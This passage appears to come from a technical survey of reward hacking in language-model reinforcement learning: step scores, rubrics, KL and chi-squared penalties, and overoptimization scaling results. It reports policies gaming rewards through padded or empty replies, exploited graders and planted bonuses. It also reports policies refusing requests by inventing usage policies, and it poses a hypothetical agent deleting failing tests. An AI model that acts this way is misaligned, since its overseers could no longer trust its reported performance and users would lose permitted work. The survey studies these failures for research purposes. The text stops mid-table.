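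A sum of small positive scores has no upper limit. A correct solution with five steps that score 0.95 each earns 9.75 in total. A wrong solution padded with 100 filler steps at 0.12 earns at least 12, so the objective favours padding. Gao and colleagues tried two repairs:

- Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and lowers any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a filler step that scored 0.12 now costs 0.38.
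- Delta replaces each score with the difference between it and the next step's score. The scores cancel in pairs, and the total is the first step's score plus the reward for the answer.

Delta resembles a potential-based bonus, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because the model writes the first step and can influence the score that remains. The model can gain at most 1 this way, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

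| Reward in training | Accuracy on the MATH test |
|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer and step scores with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2 percent is from the first pass through the data, since accuracy fell sharply later. The repairs undid the damage, but the step scores then added less than one point to what the answer check achieved alone, and only 0.2 points on the strongest model, which had 7 billion parameters. A small gain is to be expected from the way the steps were labeled. Gao and colleagues had a model finish the solution eight times from each step and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. The labels therefore came from the answer key, and the scores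 repeated its information more often and with new errors.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used richer information, the human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues. When the reward was the usual sum of step scores, training a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed by training step 25. The process reward model scored steps that planned a solution above steps that carried it out, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. Cheng and colleagues then replaced the sum with the minimum, so that a solution's reward depended on its lowest-scoring step. Because adding a step can't raise the minimum, padding a solution no longer increased its reward.

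The new rule delayed the hacking. Training was stable for more than 200 steps, and the model's average over five mathematics tests rose from 39.5 to 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 achieved by checking every final answer. But at step 270 the policy began to give empty replies or ones such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The easiest way to avoid a bad step is to write almost nothing, and the process reward model scored these replies highly because it processes text from left to right, so its score can't account for the fact that no solution will follow.

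Adding correct answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems prevented this. The answers supplied information that the step scores lacked, because "Thank you." never matches the correct answer to a mathematics problem. The average across the five tests also rose to 53.3, though almost all of the gain came from one test. Training with this mixture still collapsed in one run, which used a 7-billion-parameter general model and gave the step scores double weight. The collapse came at step 365, soon after the answer checker began accepting long, repetitive solutions.

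In later experiments, too, repairs changed the hack or postponed it. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained on scores learned from human labels ended up writing empty or nonsensical responses. When the scores were learned without such labels, the hacking began much later, and the policy instead wrote a single step and stopped. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) found that step scores kept rising after the agent's success rate had peaked and begun to fall. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) had more success by tying each step's reward to the final result. Its policy avoided the repetitive text that two other step-scoring methods produced.

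Another option is to replace the learned judge with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking each step against declared rules about the type of output it should produce. This removes the network whose mistakes a policy could exploit, but someone has to write rules that cover what matters about each step.

### Rubrics

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers often reward a policy using a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks. A rubric usually scores the finished response, so the feedback is dense because it covers many criteria, not because it covers each step. Each criterion can add information about what a good answer needs, but the reward can still be wrong if the grader misapplies the criteria or the criteria leave something out.

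Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two errors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models served as judges to check the grading. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected. On the medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weak grader but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger one.

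The weak grader typically accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims the answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the required one. A stronger grader reduces these errors because the rubric already contains the right information, but it can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the policy trained with the stronger grader to the original model on 85.8 percent of medical prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

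The way the rubrics were weighted may explain this. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the judges without a rubric were also language models, whose judgments may be wrong in other ways. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the stronger grader kept improving, but those rubrics also give about three quarters of their weight to things an answer should contain.

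In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known errors in the reward to see how a policy finds them. They added 0.5 to the rubric score whenever a response had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the feature in six of eight settings. On health questions, hacking began at step 68 for blessings and step 460 for self-praise. Hacking began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced the two together.

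Ordinary rubric training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In the two settings without hacking, the reward still favoured the feature, but Wang and colleagues suspect that it was too rare for the model to discover in the time available.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a random subset of the criteria at each training step to limit hacking. This fix is generic because it can be applied without knowing what the criteria mean. If all criteria have equal weight and training always drops the same number, a response's average score is the same as under the full rubric. Dropout may make individual criteria harder to exploit, but it can't penalize a factual error that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training.

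Rubrics can also reduce hacking when they add the right information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that over-optimization comes mainly from a reward's failure to separate excellent responses from merely great ones, which is where a strong optimizer concentrates. They report that rubric rewards aimed at this distinction substantially reduced over-optimization. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest addressing the faults in their own experiments by adding criteria that penalize specific errors. They haven't tested this, and whoever writes the criteria will need to know which errors to look for.

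## What a KL penalty does to a wrong reward, in theory

A KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, the model before reinforcement learning, but leaves the reward itself unchanged, unlike step scores and rubrics. Its effect when the reward is wrong therefore depends on what the reference policy already does.

### The best policy under the penalty

If response $y$ earns reward $r(y)$, training with a KL penalty maximizes

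$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

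$$\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. If the reference policy makes all responses equally likely, the result is the exponential formula for entropy bonuses.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior belief, the reward supplies the evidence, and the best policy is the updated belief. Suppose the reference policy writes reply A 80 percent of the time and reply B 20 percent. The chance of being inoffensive is 25 percent for A and 100 percent for B. If the reward is the logarithm of that chance and $\beta = 1$, the factors are 0.25 and 1, so the best policy writes each reply half the time. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities if we learn only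 that the reply was inoffensive. Halving $\beta$ squares the factors, as if the evidence counted twice, and A falls to 20 percent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a strong penalty makes the update modest.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is needed even with a perfect reward. Without it, the best policy gives only the top-scoring response, and people rarely want a language model that always writes the same text. They also distinguish a target $\pi^*$ that fails to express what people prefer from training that fails to reach the target. These correspond closely to objective failure and optimization failure. A wrong reward is false evidence, so even a policy that updates on it perfectly arrives at the wrong target.

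### Hacks that score the same as correct responses

Under a pass/fail reward, every passing response gets the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$. The factor cancels when we compare two passing responses, so their relative odds are the same as in the reference policy. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) conclude in *Wrong the Same Way* that if the checker never rejects a correct response, hacks make up the same share of passing responses to each prompt at the optimum as in the reference policy, for every positive $\beta$.

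Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt correctly 30 percent of the time, hacks 10 percent and fails 60 percent. Hacks make up a quarter of its passing responses. Training with a strong penalty leaves the policy almost unchanged, while training with a very weak one removes the failures, leaving 75 percent correct responses and 25 percent hacks. The chance of a hack rises from 10 to 25 percent even though neither the reward nor the penalty favours hacks over correct responses.

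The result holds for each prompt separately, but the share of passes that are hacks can still change when pooled over prompts. Suppose the reference policy passes an easy problem 80 percent of the time and a hard problem 10 percent of the time, and that hacks make up 10 percent of the passes on the easy problem and 50 percent on the hard one. Over both problems, 14 percent of its passes are hacks. Once training has made nearly every response pass, the two problems contribute equally to the passes, and the pooled share rises to 30 percent. An engineer who tracked only the pooled share might conclude that training had taught the model to prefer hacks, even though the share on each problem had not changed.

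This result describes the optimum. Real training takes gradient steps on parameters common to all prompts, often with little or no KL penalty. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the share of hacks sometimes rose above the inherited value and sometimes fell below it.

### Hacks that score higher

When a hack earns more than a correct response, the odds change by a factor that depends on the gap. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models (which usually generate images), writes this as

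$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 1.5 for a hack and 0 for a plain error, and the reference policy hacks in one of every thousand responses.

| Policy | Correct | Hack | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 0.1% | 69.9% |
| Best at $\beta = 0.5$ | 75.5% | 0.7% | 23.8% |
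| Best at $\beta = 0.2$ | 94.7% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Best at $\beta = 0.1$ | 66.9% | 33.1% | under 0.1% |
| Best at $\beta = 0.05$ | 1.3% | 98.7% | under 0.1% |

At the right strength, near $\beta = 0.2$, the penalty keeps the policy answering correctly almost 95 percent of the time, even though the reward ranks the hack first. But the proxy reward can't be used to find that strength, because it keeps rising as $\beta$ falls.

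The hack overtakes the correct answer when $\beta$ drops below

$$\frac{r(\text{hack}) - r(\text{correct})}{\log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{hack})\big)}.$$

In the example this threshold is about 0.088. If the reference policy hacked once in a million responses instead, it would be about 0.040. The threshold depends on the logarithm of the reference probability, so making the hack a thousand times rarer lets the engineer weaken the penalty by only a little more than half. If the reference policy hacked in 10 percent of responses, the hack would lead at any $\beta$ below 0.46.

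The penalty treats the hack and the correct answer differently only if their reference probabilities differ. Suppose the reference policy hacked 30 percent of the time and answered correctly once in a thousand responses. Even if the designers corrected the reward and gave the correct answer 1.5, the same penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ would keep the policy hacking about two thirds of the time.

### Rare responses with extreme scores

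In the example, the hack's reward was only half a point too high. A learned reward model might be wrong by far more on a few strange responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty can keep the policy from exploiting such errors depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error, and study how $V$ and $X$ are distributed over the reference policy's responses.

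A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$, and a light tail otherwise. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

The proof builds such a policy. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the chance of a response scoring above it to $10/t$, leaving everything else in proportion. The average reward rises by about 10 or more, since responses worth at least $t$ now turn up $10/t$ of the time. The KL cost is roughly

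$$\frac{10}{t}\,\log\frac{10/t}{\text{original chance of exceeding } t}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL penalty approaches zero as the threshold rises. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$, so the penalty does not vanish.

| Threshold $t$ | KL cost if the original chance is $1/t^3$ | KL cost if it is $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|
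| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The policy in the bottom row differs from the reference policy in only one response in 100,000, so its true reward is about the same as the reference policy's unless that one response is extremely good or bad. Its average proxy reward is at least 10 higher. Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic Goodhart when the proxy reward grows without limit but the true reward is no better than the reference policy's. The formula for $\pi^*$ does not apply here because $Z$ is infinite, so for every $\beta$ there are policies with an arbitrarily high penalized reward.

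If the reward has light tails, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL limit does. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero.

This result depends largely on the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ being independent. Because $e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, the formula then reweights them separately. If both are normally distributed, each mean rises by $\sigma^2/\beta$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 2, then at $\beta = 0.5$ the true reward rises by 2 and the error by 8. Four fifths of the apparent gain comes from the error, but the policy still improves, and it keeps improving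 as the penalty weakens.

Without independence, the guarantee fails even for small, well-behaved errors. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is correct on average at every level of true reward, but noisy for ordinary responses (true reward between −1 and 1) and exact for all others. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from ordinary responses whose errors raised their scores. Selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields a true reward of at most 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but by their assumptions it should be 1. In either case, true reward stops growing. The policy also ends up hacking in the three-response example, where the reward is bounded and so has no heavy tail.

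They then measured the tails of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with both models and 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 with Starling. The scores mostly looked like bell curves, though Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. Using the best string they found in 1 percent of responses would add 13 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

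This is decent evidence that these two models don't have the dangerous tail, at least where the search could reach. It is less direct evidence about the errors, because we can see only the total score. Even so, researchers have seen true reward fall during training with similar reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because errors depend on quality, so responses with large errors tend to be bad.

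Clipping the reward at some maximum removes the heavy tail, but it isn't always safe. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Real profits and losses have heavy tails, and an agent with a clipped reward has no reason to care how large a huge loss is. An engineer needs to know whether extreme scores are errors before removing them.

### A proxy that correlates with the true reward

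*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, replaces the condition on tails with one that seems easier for a designer to check. The correlation $\rho$ between the proxy and the true reward must be positive on the reference policy's behaviour. Average speed meets this condition in the traffic task because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes under ordinary human driving.

Their guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence in place of KL:

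$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1,$$

where $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_*$ be the standard deviations of the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. For any policy that does nothing the reference policy never does,

$$\frac{J^*(\pi)-J^*(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_*} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_R} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

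The proof first rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Subtracting $\rho$ times the true reward from the proxy leaves the proxy's error, which has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy to another policy changes the average of any quantity by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times its standard deviation under the reference policy. The error can therefore account for at most the square root in the formula, and any proxy gain beyond that must come from a gain in true reward.

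Suppose the true reward in the earlier three-response example is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The hack is so rare that the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.995. A policy that always answers correctly has a chi-squared divergence of 2.3. The theorem guarantees that it gains at least 0.63 in true reward, and the actual gain is 0.70. A policy that always hacks has a divergence of 999. Its guarantee is negative, which is consistent with its true reward falling to 0.

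The theorem suggests training on

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_R\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

In the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.047. The best policy answers correctly 98 percent of the time and hacks 2 percent of the time, which is better than the best result with a KL penalty. The formula gives the strength of the penalty directly.

But computing $\lambda$ requires the correlation, which has to be estimated from measurements of true reward. An engineer who scored 100 of the reference policy's responses by hand would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no hack. The two rewards would then match perfectly on the sample, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

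### Why chi-squared is stricter, and why states matter

If a policy moves all its probability to a response that the reference policy gives once in a thousand times, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the square root of the chi-squared divergence is about 32. For a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times, these values rise to 13.8 and about 1,000. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 reduces the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 but increases the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to about 100 million.

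*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes $\log(1+\chi^2)$. For heavy tails that shrink like $e^{-t^\theta}$ with $\theta$ below 1, bounding the Rényi divergence limits how far the proxy reward can rise, while bounding the KL divergence by the same amount may not. This limit prevents the runaway case but doesn't by itself raise the true reward.

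*Correlated Proxies* also applies the penalty to the states a policy visits, while RLHF usually compares only the probabilities of its actions. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ a lot in longer tasks. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step stays close to it in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that none of a broad class of action-based penalties, including KL and chi-squared, can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

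They tested the penalties on three of the simulators that Pan and colleagues used, on RLHF with a large reward model used in place of the true reward, and on the tomato-watering grid. In the insulin task, the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy favoured saving money. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
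|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that occurred without one, and the chi-squared penalty did best in each row. Its lead in RLHF was small compared with the variation between runs. In the epidemic task, it achieved only about a tenth of the improvement from training on the true reward.

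These results also use whichever of the tested penalty strengths scored best on the true reward, which designers usually don't have. Chi-squared and state-based penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths, so choosing a strength without the true reward is less risky with them. A second network estimated the divergence between visited states, which can't be computed exactly in such tasks, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the trained policies.

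The guarantee can stop a policy from ending up worse than the reference policy, but it doesn't ensure that training can improve on the reference. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task where some policy beats the reference on both rewards, yet the lower bound never rises above zero.

### Errors from too little data

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach chi-squared by another route. They study training on a fixed set of human comparisons, where the reward is wrong because the comparisons say little about some responses. Their starting point is direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the formula for $\pi^*$ so that the policy's own probabilities stand in for the reward:

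$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

DPO can then fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues replace $\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, with $z + \log z$. This one-line change adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty.

Adding a chi-squared term to the KL penalty lowers the limit on how much training can amplify a response. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy under KL alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. With the chi-squared term, the limit is on the order of $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. An overrated response that the reference policy gives once in a million times stays very rare under the second limit.

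Huang and colleagues prove that, with $n$ comparisons and a suitable $\beta$, their method falls short of any chosen policy $\pi$ by an amount that shrinks like $\sqrt{C/n}$. Here $C$ is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence (as defined above) of $\pi$ from the reference policy. In the three-response example, $C$ is 3.3 for the policy that always answers correctly and 1,000 for the policy that always hacks. The method can perform comparably to good policies that the data covers well, even if the data covers other policies badly. DPO has no such guarantee, and the paper gives an example where DPO does not perform comparably for any value of $\beta$.

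The proof assumes that people's choices are noisy but follow the true reward, so the errors it covers come from scarce data and shrink as $n$ grows. If people systematically prefer flattery, the method estimates that flattery is good, and more comparisons make that estimate more certain. Huang and colleagues note that it is unclear how to find the best $\beta$ from the data alone.

### When the reference policy is itself an imitation

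So far we have assumed that the designers have reason to trust the reference policy. In practice it is a network trained to imitate people, and it gives some probability to actions those people would never take. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how much this weakens the penalty.

A KL penalty can keep a policy close to a model that imitates a person without keeping it close to the person. Suppose a programmer never deletes the tests, and a model that imitates her deletes them 1 percent of the time but otherwise behaves as she does. The KL divergence from her behaviour to the model's is 0.01, so by the usual measure the model is a good imitation. A policy identical to the model receives no penalty, but its divergence from the programmer is infinite because it sometimes does something she never does.

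Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that predicts a person's behavior using every computable hypothesis, with more weight on simpler ones. For each hypothesis, there is another in which the person acts the same way until some new event happens and maximizes the reward from then on. The second needs a slightly longer program. If it is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the weight of the first. The two make identical predictions until the event happens, so data from before the event can't change their relative weight. When the event happens, the imitator still assigns a probability of about one in a million to a reward-maximizing policy. An agent can follow that policy for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, or 14 nats.

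More data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

No real system is such an imitator, so the paper also reports an experiment with the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the agent had a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

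With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Short turns also fitted more replies into the conversation. The first silences used most of the KL budget, but later ones used very little, because a language model predicts another empty turn after several in a row. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent of transcript pairs and above the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent.

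A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that turns up about once in 22,000 samples. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably much further from real teachers than from Mixtral. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty turns didn't fall, and at 20 nats it rose. Cohen and colleagues conclude that engineers should watch the total divergence over a conversation, since the average per token can be low even when one switch to bad behaviour adds a lot of divergence. The evidence comes from six trained agents and one odd reward, and it doesn't test the theorem's assumption that reward-maximizing policies are simple.

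They propose a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it. If three models put the chance of deleting the tests at 5, 1 and 0 percent, the imitator uses 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. As long as the set contains the true model, a policy's KL divergence from the person is no greater than its KL divergence from this imitator.

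Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model, and the agent may need to ask for help often at first. The guarantee also doesn't rule out anything the person sometimes does, so if the programmer sometimes deletes a failing test to get her code accepted, the policy can do the same.

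## What KL penalties have done in experiments

Researchers can compare a KL penalty with early stopping at the same KL divergence to test whether the penalty does more than limit how far training moves the policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made this comparison with OpenAI's GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human judgments are too expensive to collect throughout many training runs. This "gold" reward model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking its score from the gold model.

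They optimized in two ways: best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, and reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard training algorithm. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7 and returns to zero when $d$ is about 7.4.

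Gao and colleagues chose their formula for the gold score under best-of-n sampling using data up to 1,000 samples, and it still predicted the gold score well when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the extension raised it from 5.9 to 10.0 nats.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less than in the traffic task, where only large policies learned to block the ramp. Here, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

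### A penalty that acted like early stopping

When Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty, the gold score at a given divergence stayed the same. A penalized run followed the same curve as an unpenalized one but stopped moving along it sooner, an effect they compared to early stopping.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, as expected, because the penalized objective favours getting as much proxy reward as possible for each unit of divergence. But gold reward did not measurably improve, so the extra proxy reward came from the proxy's errors. Since the penalty only widened the gap between the two scores, Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all their other experiments.

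Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO itself limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version, which indirectly slows its drift from the starting policy, so the policy was still somewhat restrained in their runs with no KL penalty. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty did, and Gao and colleagues didn't know why.

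### The same pattern without a separate reward model

DPO trains a policy directly on human comparisons, and its coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

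For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as a weaker constraint let the policy move further. With a weak constraint, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the 2022 curve, so the experiment supports the rise and fall more than the exact formula.

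A policy trained with DPO can over-optimize even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues trace this to the responses that the comparisons leave out. Suppose the reference policy makes three responses equally likely, and the data contains only two comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the first two responses are equally likely. A policy can meet this condition by giving each of them a probability of one half, or by giving almost all the probability to the third response, which nobody has judged. The loss does not prevent this, even though its derivation starts from a KL penalty.

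Larger models over-optimized less, and the largest one trained with IPO hardly over-optimized at all. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so this is consistent with the 2022 results, where larger reward models helped but policy size made little difference.

At every model size, the length of a response explained more of the change in its probability when the KL budget was small. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little room to change relies more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't remove the over-optimization.

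The training statistics were little help in choosing $\beta$. Neither a model's loss nor its accuracy in ranking pairs of responses predicted summary quality well after controlling for model size.

### Later results for and against the penalty

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found a benefit that early stopping doesn't easily explain. They trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions, using a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. They applied early stopping to every run, with or without a penalty. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference response.

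| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

If the penalty were only a form of early stopping, it should have added little here. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, since Ackermann and colleagues tried several penalty weights for each model and kept the best. The training algorithm may also matter, because they made only one update per batch of responses. PPO's built-in limit on policy change has no effect in that setting, so an explicit penalty can make more difference. This would explain why the two results differ, but it is a guess.

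Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, got a result closer to the one from 2022. They used the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models on its scores as proxy judges. When the proxy judges scored without reasoning first, every policy hacked severely. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their gold scores fell. A larger judge delayed the hacking, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

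The same experiments exposed a weakness in using one model to stand in for the true reward. Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring earned high gold scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and then praising the refusal. One of these policies, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of creative writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. A rising gold score is therefore good evidence of quality only if the policy hasn't learned to exploit the gold judge too. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged in 2022 that their design has a related limit, because it leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people actually want.

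### One set of problems, two rewards

The clearest contrast comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ackermann and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on it with two rewards. One used rules to check the final answer. The other replaced that check with a score from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which received the solution and the correct answer as input. Both also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

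| Training | 0.5B, rules | 1.5B, rules | 0.5B, model judge | 1.5B, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
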